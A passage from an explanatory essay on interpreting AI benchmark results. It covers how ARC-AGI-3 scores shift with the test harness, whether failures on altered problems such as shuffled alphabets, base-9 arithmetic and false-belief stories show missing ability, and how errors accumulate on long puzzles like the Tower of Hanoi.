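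Suppose a model completes the first three of five levels and takes twice the baseline number of actions on each. It earns a quarter of the credit for those levels, which are worth 40% of the game, so it scores 10%. A reader who sees only the total can't tell how much credit the model lost by getting stuck at level four and how much by wasting moves before that. In the newsletter essay *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, Alberto took a score of 7.8% to mean that the model had solved fewer than one game in ten. It might have completed many more levels than that suggests, but inefficiently. He also wrote that people reliably score above 90%, which is far higher than OpenAI's estimate for the average tester.

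The scoring rule has changed. When the test came out in March 2026, the baseline was the second-best of the ten testers, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro then led with 0.37%, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 with 0.25%. In the Foundation's revised April paper, which uses the median baseline, Opus 4.6 leads with 0.50% and Gemini has 0.40%. The easier baseline can't be the whole explanation, because the score of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 fell from 0.26% to 0.20%. The change of leader matters little when every model scores below 1%, but it shows that readers need to know the scoring rule as well as the other test conditions.

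### A harness that discarded the model's reasoning

In July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on the semi-private games, the highest score at the time. OpenAI found the result puzzling because the model had beaten commercial video games and solved open problems in mathematics. Its researchers examined how the official harness handled the model's memory.

The harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could still see its earlier moves and the short notes in its replies, but not the plans and insights behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages, including the model's early moves.

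OpenAI reran the 25 public games with two settings that it uses in its own products. One keeps the model's reasoning from turn to turn. The other, called compaction, summarises the history when it grows too long instead of cutting it off. With these settings, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 38.3%, up from 13.3%, and wrote about a sixth as much text. It also completed all six levels of a public game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first.

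OpenAI gives one score for both changes together, so the figures don't show how much each contributed. Its harness also allowed 175,000 tokens of history instead of 175,000 characters, though the company says these are nearly the same length for text made up mostly of grids. OpenAI was testing its own product, but the model and the games were the same in both runs, so the experiment is good evidence that the low score on the public games came partly from the harness.

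The official 7.8% doesn't belong in this comparison, because it comes from the semi-private games. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compared the 38.3% with Claude Opus 5's 30.2%, which, like the 7.8%, comes from the semi-private games. Nobody can correct for the difference between the public and semi-private games with confidence. The Foundation's April paper describes the public games as easier, while ARC Prize's *Official Testing Policy* describes them as harder and predicts higher scores on the semi-private ones. Under the official harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones, which fits the paper better than the policy.

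The experiment also makes an earlier diagnosis less certain. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* used the models' written reasoning to look for the causes of their failures. According to the summary in Rodionov (2026), *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification*, the models sometimes noticed what an action did but failed to fit it into a general rule, or completed an early level without learning anything they could use later. A player who forgot every thought after each move would probably make the same mistakes as one who reasoned poorly, so the records can't show whether GPT-5.5 lacked the ability to reason or the memory to use that ability.

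### One model, two harnesses

In September 2026, ARC Prize, as the Foundation is also known, reported a larger difference, this time from its own tests on the semi-private games. The report, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, gives the model's scores under two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for every company's models, and the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses the developer's own memory features, which for GPT-6 Astra means keeping hidden reasoning between turns and summarising long histories. ARC Prize also varied the reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model reasons before it replies.

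| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra scored higher with the Provider Adapter and reasoning effort set to none than with the Standard harness at maximum effort. The best run with the adapter also cost less, at $18,817 compared with $26,098 for the best run with the Standard harness. Differences of a point or two within the adapter column mean little, because ARC Prize's policy is to run each test only once. The same policy caps the cost of a run at $10,000, but every run in the table cost more.

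In the Standard column, a model that did no hidden reasoning scored twice as high as one that did a little. This may be because a model with hidden reasoning switched off reasons in its visible reply, which the Standard harness carries over to the next turn. At low effort, it may do the same reasoning in hidden text, which the harness discards. If so, the Standard score partly measures whether a model reasons in the part of its output that the harness keeps.

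The bottom row also helps explain why the adapter works. With effort set to none, there should be little hidden reasoning to keep, yet the score still rose from 35.2% to 96.7%, so most of that gain probably came from how the adapter preserves and summarises the history of the game.

Many readers first saw the 99.9% score beside GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that TNW's own coverage had made this comparison. Under the Standard harness, the model that scored 99.9% scored 62.7%. That is still a very large improvement over 7.8%, and memory settings can't explain it, because both models had to rely on their own notes.

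### Equal conditions and usual conditions

ARC Prize defends the Standard harness as fair, since models from different companies can be compared only if they all play through the same interface. It also believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games under these conditions, because an AGI should not need a person to prepare it for each new task. ARC Prize's testers had no briefing and no outside tools. Under its testing policy, everyone who takes the test, human or AI, should go through the same procedure, to reduce false positives about progress towards AGI.

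The same procedure does not place the same demands on everyone. The human testers remembered what they had been thinking a moment earlier, and GPT-5.6 Sol did not. A fairer comparison would make people write a note after each move, wipe their memory and hand them the note. Some would presumably do badly, but nobody would conclude that they couldn't learn a simple game. A harness that keeps the model's reasoning therefore seems closer to the human test than the official harness was.

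In ARC Prize's favour, the instructions warned the model that its entire reply would be carried to the next turn, and a generally intelligent player who knew this might be expected to write good notes. Astra recorded positions, rules and unfinished plans in a compact notation it had invented for the game, and ARC Prize found its notes more precise than those of other models. Taking useful notes in an unfamiliar situation is a real skill that the Standard harness can detect. A low score is a false negative only if someone concludes from it that the model can't work out the rules of a new game.

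OpenAI's main argument is that a test should use the settings that people use. Its models learn during training to reason privately and to build on that reasoning later, and ChatGPT and OpenAI's coding product, Codex, both preserve that reasoning. A score obtained without it is weak evidence of how the model will behave in those products. Burnell and colleagues prefer testing whole systems for the same reason. But if each developer picks its own settings, comparing two companies' scores means comparing their products, not just their models. OpenAI also has an obvious interest in recommending the settings that favour its models.

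The two arguments support different conclusions, so they conflict less than the public dispute suggested. The Standard harness is the right test of whether a model's note-taking has improved, while the Provider Adapter is the right test of whether Astra can learn an unfamiliar game when it can remember what it was doing. ARC Prize has in effect accepted this, and now reports both scores with the harness named beside each.

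### Harnesses built for the test

Once a test allows some help, its makers have to decide how much. The April paper describes a specialised harness, built by researchers at Duke University, that let the model write short programs to search its own history of moves. On a variant of a game called TR87, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% with the harness and 0% without it. On another game, BP35, the model scored 0% with or without the harness.

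The Foundation concludes that success with such harnesses doesn't carry over from games their builders have seen to games they haven't. The Decoder's March article likewise says the 97.1% came from a known game. But the paper lists the three games the builders worked with, and neither TR87 nor BP35 is among them. Unless the builders had seen the variant of TR87, the example shows only that the harness helped enormously with one new game and not at all with another.

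The Foundation also infers from the 97.1% score that the way models receive the grids was not limiting their performance. That follows, at least for this game, because the model solved it from grids in the same format. But the result doesn't rule out poor memory as the obstacle, since the Duke harness was designed to help with memory. The jump from 0% to 97.1% was an early sign of what OpenAI found three months later.

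Rodionov gave GPT-5.6 Sol far more help on the public games. His system used Codex, which let the model keep files and run programs. In the most demanding version, the model had to write a program that simulated the game and check that the program reproduced everything the model had seen so far. With this version, the model completed every level of all 25 games and scored about 99% for efficiency. At the highest reasoning effort, it also completed every level in a version that asked only for a written description of the game. The same model had scored 13.3% on the same games with the official harness and 38.3% with OpenAI's. Rodionov warns against treating the result as evidence of general ability, because the model came out after the games were public and he did not test it on private ones.

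In his reply to OpenAI, quoted in The Decoder's report on GPT-5.6 Sol, Chollet ruled out harnesses that are "custom-made to solve the benchmark" or contain knowledge of its format. He accepted general settings that were not developed for ARC-AGI-3 and are available to every customer. He conceded that using different settings for different companies creates "a potential parity issue", but thought this acceptable if testers report the settings and the cost.

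An extreme case shows the reason for drawing the line there. The Foundation has released a harness that replays human solutions and scores 100% on the public games with no contribution from the model. Keeping a model's reasoning, by contrast, gives it no information about any game and helps with many other tasks. Rodionov's system falls between the two. Codex is a general product, but he instructs the model to build and maintain a theory of the game, which is part of what ARC-AGI-3 is supposed to test. In a similar experiment, Astra wrote its own maze solvers and planning programs. ARC Prize treats that result as a measure of the model and its tools together, because the human testers could not run code.

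Under Chollet's rule, whether help is allowed depends on where it came from, not on how much it does. This makes the rule easy to apply, but general features may gradually take over work that the test was meant to leave to the model. In April, the Foundation predicted that the best ideas from outside harnesses would end up inside the developers' own systems. Its example was writing out reasoning step by step, which began as a prompting technique and later became part of the models. If a developer built Rodionov's instructions into a product for all customers, Chollet's rule might eventually permit them.

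### From the games to general intelligence

A score reported with its harness shows how well a model plays the games under that harness, but doesn't establish how well the games measure intelligence. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports a score of 30.16% in July, nearly four times the previous record, and ARC Prize attributed the gain to better reasoning. If that is right, Cronbach and Meehl's method predicts a similar improvement on other tests that involve learning new games.

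Some evidence comes from Witness, a private set of interactive puzzles by Guanghan Ning. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*, Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor, Opus 4.8, on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3. On a puzzle with common rules, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before making a move. On one that combined rules in a less familiar way, it scored below Opus 4.8. Ning thinks this pattern fits training on similar games, though his test can't show what Anthropic trained the model on. The two tests may also measure somewhat different skills, so the smaller gain on Witness does not prove that the gain on ARC-AGI-3 is inflated.

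The same question applies to high scores such as Astra's. With the Provider Adapter and maximum effort, Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. TNW reports that OpenAI presented the score as the beginning of the AGI era. ARC Prize called the model a major advance but declined to call it AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, while many problems outside them have neither.

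## Whether failure on an altered problem shows missing ability

Researchers alter problems so that a memorised answer no longer works, then check whether a model can still solve them. A lower score may mean that the model relied on memory for the familiar version, or that it has the ability but struggled with a task demand that the alteration added.

Suppose a model has to write its own answers, which makes lucky guesses unlikely, and scores 80% on a familiar test and 40% on an altered version. It may have the ability to do 40% of the problems and have memorised the answers to two-thirds of the rest, which gives 0.40 + 0.60 × 0.67 = 0.80 on the familiar test. The 80% could then lead to a false positive. Or it may have the ability to do 80% of the problems but slip on half of those once they are altered, which gives 0.80 × (1 − 0.50) = 0.40. The 40% could then lead to a false negative. A good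 alteration lowers the rate of correct answers given without the ability and doesn't change the rate of slips, but the two scores can't show which rate changed, and both may have.

### Analogies in the ordinary alphabet

Researchers have debated this question most thoroughly over letter-string analogies, which the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter devised as a simple way to study how people make analogies. For example, if abcd changes to abce, how should ijkl change? Most people answer ijkm, replacing the last letter with the next one in the alphabet.

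Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2022), in *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave problems like this to GPT-3 and 57 university students. The problems used six kinds of change, such as extending a sequence, removing a repeated letter or sorting letters into order. Harder problems added complications, such as reversing the second string or doubling each of its letters. GPT-3's odds of a right answer were 1.76 times the students', and the problem types that were hard for the students were mostly hard for GPT-3 too (a correlation of 0.70). Webb and colleagues concluded that GPT-3 had acquired an ability to reason by analogy without training on the task.

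Lucky guesses can't explain the result, because almost any string a solver might write is wrong. Memorised items are also unlikely to explain the whole study, which included a new test made of digit grids and problems that applied a rule from letters to words such as "cold cool warm". But the alphabet is one of the most familiar sequences in written text, so a model that has learned only which letter comes after l could solve the ijkl problem without any general notion of "next".

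### Shuffled alphabets

Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, kept solvers from relying on the familiar order of the alphabet by moving between 2 and 20 letters to new places or replacing the letters with other symbols. They printed the new alphabet above each problem. An earlier study by Hodel and West had used a fully shuffled alphabet, which begins xylkwbfztn and ends pdicse. Lewis and Mitchell discuss a problem in that alphabet: if bfzt changes to bfzn, how should pdic change?

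In this alphabet n follows t, so the rule is again to replace the last letter with the next one. The letter after c is s, so the answer is pdis. A model that used the ordinary alphabet would write pdid.

On problems without added complications, people got 75% right across all the alphabets, compared with 49% for GPT-3, 45% for GPT-4 and 35% for GPT-3.5. People did about equally well with every alphabet, while the models did worse with the altered ones and worst with symbols.

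Lewis and Mitchell recruited 263 people, whose results rule out the explanation that an unfamiliar alphabet makes these problems harder for everyone. The researchers also checked whether the models understood the new order by asking which letter came after or before a given one. When the letters had been rearranged, GPT-4 named the next letter correctly every time and the previous letter 97% of the time, so it was not ignoring the printed alphabet. GPT-3 named the next letter correctly 82% of the time, and GPT-3.5 named the previous letter correctly 75% of the time, so misunderstanding may explain some of these older models' failures. The introduction about a "fictional alphabet" can't explain the models' drop in accuracy, because the problems in the ordinary alphabet had the same introduction.

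The contrast between people and models was clear only on the simplest problems. With one added complication, people's accuracy was 36% and GPT-4's was 27%. People also did much worse when symbols replaced the letters. Lewis and Mitchell's participants did better than the students in the original study on the simple problems in the ordinary alphabet, so whether GPT-3 outperforms people on these problems depends partly on which people take the test.

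### The reply that the models could not count

Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) replied in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* that a shuffled alphabet adds a task demand. They said that solving the item above requires converting letters into positions. The string bfzt occupies places 6 to 9, and n is in place 10. Language models were known to be bad at counting items in a list, so they could fail even if they could reason by analogy.

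To test this, Webb and colleagues gave a version of GPT-4 a tool for running computer code. Nobody told it to use the tool, but it usually wrote short programs that looked up each letter's position. GPT-4 did much worse than people on the shuffled alphabet without the tool, but its performance did not differ significantly from theirs when it had the tool. The table below uses the published error counts to show GPT-4's results with code, out of ten problems of each kind. The right-hand column covers problems in which the letters were two places apart or the change moved a letter two places.

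| Kind of change | One place | Two places |
|---|---|---|
| Extend the sequence | 10 | 1 |
| Replace the last letter with a later one | 10 | 9 |
| Replace the first letter with an earlier one | 8 | 8 |
| Remove a repeated letter | 9 | 9 |
| Repair a sequence with one wrong letter | 0 | 0 |
| Sort the letters | 3 | 3 |

GPT-4 could clearly find a rule in one unfamiliar string and apply it to another. Memory of the published problems is a poor explanation, because GPT-4 with code did about equally well on a second shuffled alphabet that the researchers had just made up. The single success on extending a sequence by two places also supports the counting explanation, because GPT-4 used code there to measure the distance between the letters. In the nine failures, it did not measure the distance and wrongly assumed that it was one.

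Even with code, GPT-4 failed all 20 problems that required it to repair a sequence. In 16 of them, its answer followed a simpler rule that also fitted the example, so these failures may reflect its choice of rule more than its ability to count.

GPT-4 without code had to give only the answer, while GPT-4 with code could reason at length before answering. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from the reasoning rather than from better counting. A third condition, in which GPT-4 could write out its reasoning but not run programs, would have separated the two effects.

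Lewis and Mitchell argue that the problems don't require knowing each letter's position in the alphabet. A solver can see that s comes next without knowing that c is in place 24. They also point out that Hofstadter meant letter strings to test general mechanisms of analogy, without arithmetic on letters. Their comprehension check supports them, since GPT-4 named the next letter almost perfectly. But it answered those questions one at a time. In an analogy, it had to find the relation in the first pair, locate the right letter in the second string and look up its neighbour, all without writing anything down. A model may be able to do each step alone but lack the computation to combine them at once.

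Millière and Rathkopf take a middle position. They accept that people may not number the letters, but say that people still have to keep track of how many steps to take along the alphabet. Looking back at the printed list makes this easy. A model also has the list in its input, so access to the list can't be the difference, but finding a place in it may be harder for a model. This account is plausible for problems where the solver moves two places, which involves a small count, but it explains less about the simplest problems, where the solver moves only one.

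Lewis and Mitchell also altered the digit grids from the original study, in which the solver completes a three-by-three pattern of numbers with the last cell blank. When they moved the blank to a random cell, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 81% to 48%, while people's rose slightly, from 72% to 77%. GPT-4 correctly identified the position of the blank in all nine checks. Difficulty counting through an alphabet can't explain the drop, because the task doesn't involve one.

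Moving the blank may have added a different task demand. When the last cell is blank, a model can produce the answer by continuing the text, as it was trained to do. When the blank is in the middle, it has to infer the missing content from the text on both sides. The result is still evidence against a fully general method for solving the grids, but weaker evidence that GPT-4 could not recognize the patterns. GPT-4's accuracy barely changed, at 79%, when symbols replaced digits in grids that did not depend on numerical order, so unfamiliar symbols alone were not enough to make it fail.

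### Children and an invented alphabet

Stevenson, Pafford and colleagues (2024), in *Can large language models generalize analogy solving like children can?*, used simpler problems that children could solve. They tested 42 children aged 7 to 9, 62 adults and four models on five problems in each of three alphabets. The third was an invented list of 12 keyboard symbols.

| Solver | Latin | Greek | Symbols |
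|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 88% | 91% | 89% |
| Children | 62% | 66% | 67% |
| GPT-4o | 85% | 63% | 48% |
| Claude 3.5 | 68% | 62% | 46% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 79% | 74% | 27% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 60% | 39% | 14% |

GPT-4o did much better than the children in the Latin alphabet and worse than them with the symbols. Most of the strings had only two characters and the list was short, so the problems needed very little counting. Stevenson and colleagues also asked the models directly which symbol came one or two places before or after another. Claude 3.5 answered these questions about equally well in all three alphabets, although its analogies became worse. Trouble finding places in the list therefore can't fully explain Claude's decline. Llama did have trouble with these questions in the symbol list, as the counting reply would predict.

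When the researchers tested each rule on its own, all four models could repeat a symbol in any alphabet but often failed to go back one place or forward two in the symbol list. Repeating a symbol doesn't require knowing the order. This suggests that the models could copy a change from one string to another but had trouble using an unfamiliar order.

Researchers disagree about whether that difficulty is a task demand or part of reasoning by analogy. Stevenson and colleagues think the models lack a flexible concept of an alphabet as an ordered sequence. They cite *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models* (2025), which found stable patterns of activity inside models for concepts such as "antonym", but not for "previous" and "next". This fits the idea that the models learned what comes next separately for each familiar list. But *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models* cautions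 that differences between the tasks might explain why letter strings did not share a pattern with other "next" problems.

People and models were not tested under quite the same conditions. People saw Greek letters, whereas the models received the letters' names, such as "alpha". More importantly, the researchers limited each of the models' answers to 10 tokens, which left no room to work through a problem. Mitchell's list of publications dates the journal version to 2026, but the models are from 2024 and did not reason before answering.

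### Addition in base nine

In *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023), Wu, Qiu and colleagues altered 11 tasks in a similar way and called the new versions counterfactual tasks. In one, models added two-digit numbers in base 9, which has no digit 9, so the number after 18 is 20. In base 9, 46 + 37 is 84 instead of 83, because 6 and 7 make one nine with four left over. A model that understands carrying should only need to carry at nine instead of ten. Other tasks involved chess openings with the knights and bishops swapped, or programs in a version of Python that numbers list items from one instead of zero.

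GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude and PaLM-2 nearly always did worse on the altered tasks. In arithmetic, some scores fell from almost perfect to almost zero. Wu and colleagues checked whether the models understood the number base by asking them for the number after a given one. GPT-4 usually passed such checks across the tasks. Telling the models to reason step by step did not remove the gap. Showing them up to 16 worked additions narrowed it but did not close it.

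The differences between bases are good evidence that familiarity matters. The models did better at arithmetic in base 8 than in base 9, and better in base 16 than in base 11. Programmers use bases 8 and 16, so these are more common in training data. If distance from base 10 made the problems hard, the models should have done better in bases 9 and 11, which are closer to it.

People also make more mistakes with procedures they seldom use, so familiarity doesn't settle whether the low scores are false negatives. Wu and colleagues suppose that people could do the altered tasks given enough time, but they didn't test anyone. They also acknowledge that the altered tasks may be harder. Sums in base 9 have more digits on average, and a musician asked to name a note of a melody in an unusual key may first recall the note in the usual key and then convert it.

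One of their drawing tasks shows how an alteration can cause errors in using an ability that a model does have. GPT-3.5 had to write programs that drew an object upright, upside down or rotated. When the object was upright, 99% of the programs were valid code, but this fell to between 62% and 75% for the other orientations. The rules for valid code are the same in every case. GPT-3.5 could plainly follow them, and the unfamiliar drawing task seems to have interfered with their use.

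Wu and colleagues conclude that the models combined general methods with habits specific to the usual versions of the tasks. The models mostly did better than chance on the altered tasks, and those that did better on the original tasks tended to do better on the altered ones too. The ordinary scores therefore overstated the models' general ability but still partly reflected it.

### False-belief stories

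In 2023, the psychologist Michal Kosinski reported that GPT models could solve stories from classic experiments on children's theory of mind. In one type of story, a bag full of popcorn is labeled "chocolate", and someone who has never looked inside reads the label. The model has to say what she thinks the bag contains. In the first version of his paper, one GPT-3.5 model, davinci-003, solved 93% of the tasks, about as many as nine-year-old children.

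Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis objected in Communications of the ACM that the models' training data almost certainly included many discussions of these experiments. Scientific articles had cited the two original papers more than 11,000 times, and at least seven Wikipedia articles discussed the experiments. Psychologists can reuse a famous story with three-year-olds because the children haven't read the paper. In one altered story, Mark moves Anne's bookmark while she is away, and ChatGPT failed to infer that she would expect to find it where she had left it.

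The psychologist Tomer Ullman made small changes to Kosinski's stories about false beliefs. In one story, a bag of popcorn is labelled as chocolate, and Ullman made the bag transparent. The person can then see the popcorn and has no reason to believe the label, but GPT-3.5 still answered that she expected chocolate. This change hardly makes the story harder, since it removes the false belief, so failures like this are strong evidence that the model was following the outline of a familiar story. But Ullman used a handful of examples, chosen to expose a weakness, so they can't show how often the model would fail on ordinary new stories.

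Kosinski later tightened his own test. Each of 40 tasks had eight versions, including some in which the character's belief was true, and a model had to get all eight right. Davinci-003 solved 20% of these tasks and GPT-4 solved 75%, about as many as six-year-old children. A model that always picks the false belief can't solve any of these tasks. But a model with independent errors could answer 82% of the individual questions correctly and still solve only about 20% of the tasks (0.82^8 ≈ 0.20). The drop from 93% to 20% therefore exaggerates how much of the original success came from a shortcut.

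Memorised stories can't explain every success on controlled tests of this kind. Kouwenhoven and colleagues tested the largest OLMo 2 model on stories that were not in its training data. With one of the two endings they tried, the model was mostly right about both true and false beliefs.

### School mathematics with new numbers

In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 problems from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, into templates and generated 50 versions of each with different names and numbers. Most models scored lower on average on the new versions than on the originals, and the researchers took this as a sign that the models matched familiar patterns instead of reasoning.

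For many of the models, the difference was too small to support that conclusion. Each model's original score came from only 100 problems. At an accuracy of 90%, the standard error of such a score is at most

√(0.90 × 0.10 / 100) = 0.03

or 3 percentage points, so chance alone could move it by about 6 points in either direction. It might seem significant that most models dropped together, but they all took the same 100 original problems. If those happened to be slightly easier than the typical version of their templates, every model would tend to do worse on the new ones, whether or not it had memorised anything. The arithmetic also becomes harder if the new numbers are larger. The strongest models hardly dropped at all, and GPT-4o scored about 95% on both sets.

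Another alteration had much larger effects. It added a remark that sounded relevant but didn't affect the answer, for example that five of the kiwis someone had picked were smaller than average. Many models subtracted the five kiwis. The worst drop was about 65 points, far more than chance could produce. This alteration also tests whether the solver can recognise irrelevant information. That is arguably part of mathematical reasoning, but school problems seldom include irrelevant numbers, and people might make the same mistake. Without human scores on the altered problems, the size of the models' drop is hard to interpret.

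### Models that reason before they answer

Most of these experiments used models that answered immediately or after a simple instruction to reason step by step. *GSM-Symbolic* included OpenAI's o1-preview, an early model trained to reason at length. The irrelevant remarks lowered its score by about 17 points, compared with about 32 for GPT-4o. The drop from changing only names and numbers was already negligible in GPT-4o, which was not a reasoning model.

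The letter-string experiments and *Reasoning or Reciting?* tested no reasoning models, so their scores are a poor guide to what current models can do. Reasoning almost eliminated GPT-5.2's errors on counting tasks, which is a reason to expect better results now. If counting was the main obstacle in the shuffled alphabets, a reasoning model should do nearly as well on them as on the ordinary alphabet. If it still did much worse, the argument that counting explains the earlier failures would be much weaker.

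If models trained to reason at length did better on the altered problems, the result would be harder to interpret than if they still failed. The training may have given them a new ability, or it may have removed a bottleneck that kept them from using one they already had. To tell which, a researcher would have to test the same model with reasoning on and off, which would at least hold its training constant. The test would also need new alphabets, because the published letter-string problems date from 2024 or earlier and current models may have trained on them.

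### What a fair alteration needs

The experiments on analogies show why researchers should test people on the same change. In one of them, Lewis and Mitchell asked which of two stories was more like a third and then reworded the right answer so that its sentences no longer resembled the original's. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 86% to 72%, which looks like evidence of a shortcut. But people's accuracy fell too, from 78% to 70%. A simple way to allow for this is to subtract the human drop from the model's:

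excess drop = (model's original − altered score) − (people's original − altered score)

| Alteration | Model's drop | People's drop | Excess drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blank moved in digit grids, GPT-4 | 33.3 | −5.6 | 38.9 |
| Symbols instead of digits in grids, GPT-4 | 1.8 | 1.1 | 0.7 |
| Right story reworded, GPT-4 | 13.9 | 8.5 | 5.4 |
| Symbols instead of Latin letters, GPT-4o and children | 37 | −5 | 42 |

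All figures are in percentage points, and a negative drop means people did better on the altered version. With only 18 stories, each in two orders, the excess of 5.4 points could easily be chance. The excesses of about 40 points are too large to dismiss as chance.

If an alteration lowers a model's score much more than people's scores, that alone doesn't show that the model lacks the ability being tested. A change that is trivial for people can add a task demand for a model, as moving the blank may have done. People and the model also have to be tested under similar conditions, which isn't the case when only the model is limited to 10 tokens.

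Researchers also need to check that the model understands the new rule. If it can't name the next letter in a shuffled alphabet, its failure at analogies in that alphabet is weak evidence that it can't reason by analogy. The check should resemble the step that the full problem requires, and the model should be allowed the same amount of reasoning on both. Even then, passing the check only makes it unlikely that the model failed because it misunderstood the rule.

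The hardest requirement to meet is that the original and altered problems be equally difficult for a solver who has memorised neither. Wu and colleagues doubt that an objective measure of difficulty exists. But researchers can choose comparisons in which the more familiar problem is the harder one, as with bases 8 and 9. They can also alter a problem so that the memorised answer is still correct. If a model fails that version too, the unfamiliar presentation is probably at least part of the cause.

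Researchers should choose their alterations before they see which ones a model fails. Someone who tries many alterations and publishes only those that the model fails will exaggerate its weakness. In Communications of the ACM, Marcus and Davis describe a case where selecting problems exaggerated a model's progress instead. The blogger Scott Alexander had retested six examples that GPT-3 once failed, and a newer version gave reasonable answers to four of them. When Marcus and Davis retested their whole collection, the share of right answers had risen only from 45% to 50%. Alexander's sample could reveal only improvement, because it contained no problems that the older version had solved.

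## Whether failure on long puzzles shows a limit of reasoning or of output

Researchers can also make a problem harder without changing its rules by making it longer. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple did this with four puzzles in *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025). Models that solved the small versions failed completely on the large ones, which the researchers interpreted as a limit of reasoning. Critics replied that the models could work out the method but either could not write out such long answers or declined to.

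### Four puzzles that grow

With puzzles, a tester can set the difficulty exactly, and a program can check every move.

| Puzzle | Task | Moves needed |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move N disks from the first of three pegs to the third, one at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one | 2^N − 1 |
| Checker Jumping | Swap N red and N blue checkers in a row with one empty space, without moving any backwards | (N + 1)² − 1 |
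| River Crossing | Ferry N actors and their N agents across a river, never leaving an actor with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there | 11 for three pairs |
| Blocks World | Rearrange N blocks into a given stack, moving only the top block of any stack | Roughly in proportion to N |

The main tests used Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's models, with and without reasoning, and OpenAI's o3-mini. Each model made 25 attempts at each puzzle size. Claude and the DeepSeek models could write up to 64,000 tokens per attempt. An attempt failed if it contained a single wrong move.

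Reasoning helped at medium sizes, but every model's accuracy fell to almost zero beyond a certain size. On the Tower of Hanoi, the reasoning models' accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight disks. Near the collapse, they wrote less reasoning than on smaller puzzles, although they had plenty of tokens left. Putting a solution method in the prompt for two of the puzzles made little difference. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had not developed general problem-solving abilities for planning.

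To solve a long puzzle, a model must work out what to do and then do it hundreds of times without a mistake. When a test gives credit only for a perfect list of moves, a failure doesn't show which of these abilities was missing.

### How small errors add up

Suppose a model knows the method for the Tower of Hanoi and makes each move correctly with probability p, whatever happened before. Its chance of a perfect solution is

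P(solved) = p^(2^N − 1)

The table shows this chance for two values of p. The token counts assume about 10 tokens per move.

| Disks | Moves | Tokens for the answer | Solved if p = 0.999 | Solved if p = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 | 97% | 73% |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 77% | 8% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 36% | under 0.01% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | 2% | under 0.01% |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |

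A model that gets 99.9% of its moves right has a 23% chance of making at least one mistake on the Tower of Hanoi with eight disks and a 64% chance with ten. Its reasoning is the same in both cases, so a steep fall in accuracy does not by itself show that reasoning has broken down.

However, a constant error rate doesn't fit the Apple results, because each move was more error-prone on larger puzzles. With ten disks, the models typically made their first wrong move around move 100, which suggests an error rate of about 1% per move. At that rate, Claude should have solved the five-disk puzzle only 73% of the time, but it was almost perfect. Claude also sometimes failed before move 50 with twelve disks, even though it got past move 100 with ten.

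Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, offer an explanation that doesn't require reasoning to fail. To write each token, a model has to pick out the few earlier tokens that matter and ignore the rest. It does this slightly inaccurately, and the inaccuracies build up over a long text until they tip it into writing a wrong token. The resulting formula has two adjustable numbers, a noise rate r and the number of ways in which an error can go. If the latter is 2, the accuracy a on a task of length c is

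a = 1 − exp(−1 / (r c²))

Accuracy then stays near 100% on short tasks and drops quickly on longer ones. A model that solves 90% of tasks of length 100 will solve 44% at length 200 and 13% at length 400. If its errors were independent, it would solve 81% and 66%.

Raju and Netrapalli tested the formula on a ten-disk Tower of Hanoi. They numbered the disks in random order so that a memorised solution would not work, and gave the models a simple rule that determined every move. As they asked for more moves, the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 collapsed much as in the Apple study, and the formula fit the decline. Raju and Netrapalli conclude that the collapse came from an accumulation of small errors rather than a failure of reasoning.

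The match shows that accumulated noise could produce the collapse, but a formula with two adjustable parameters can fit many falling curves. The formula also failed completely to fit Gemini 2.5 Pro's results on ordinary addition until the researchers made the model follow one fixed procedure. They suspect the model had been switching methods as the numbers got longer. If a model did that on the Tower of Hanoi, its failure would be partly a failure of reasoning.

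### A rebuttal that began as a joke

The best-known reply to the Apple study, Lawsen's *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), appeared within days. It argued that models cut long answers short, that some River Crossing puzzles had no solution, and that models could solve the Tower of Hanoi if allowed to write a program. Lawsen credited Anthropic's Claude Opus with most of the writing.

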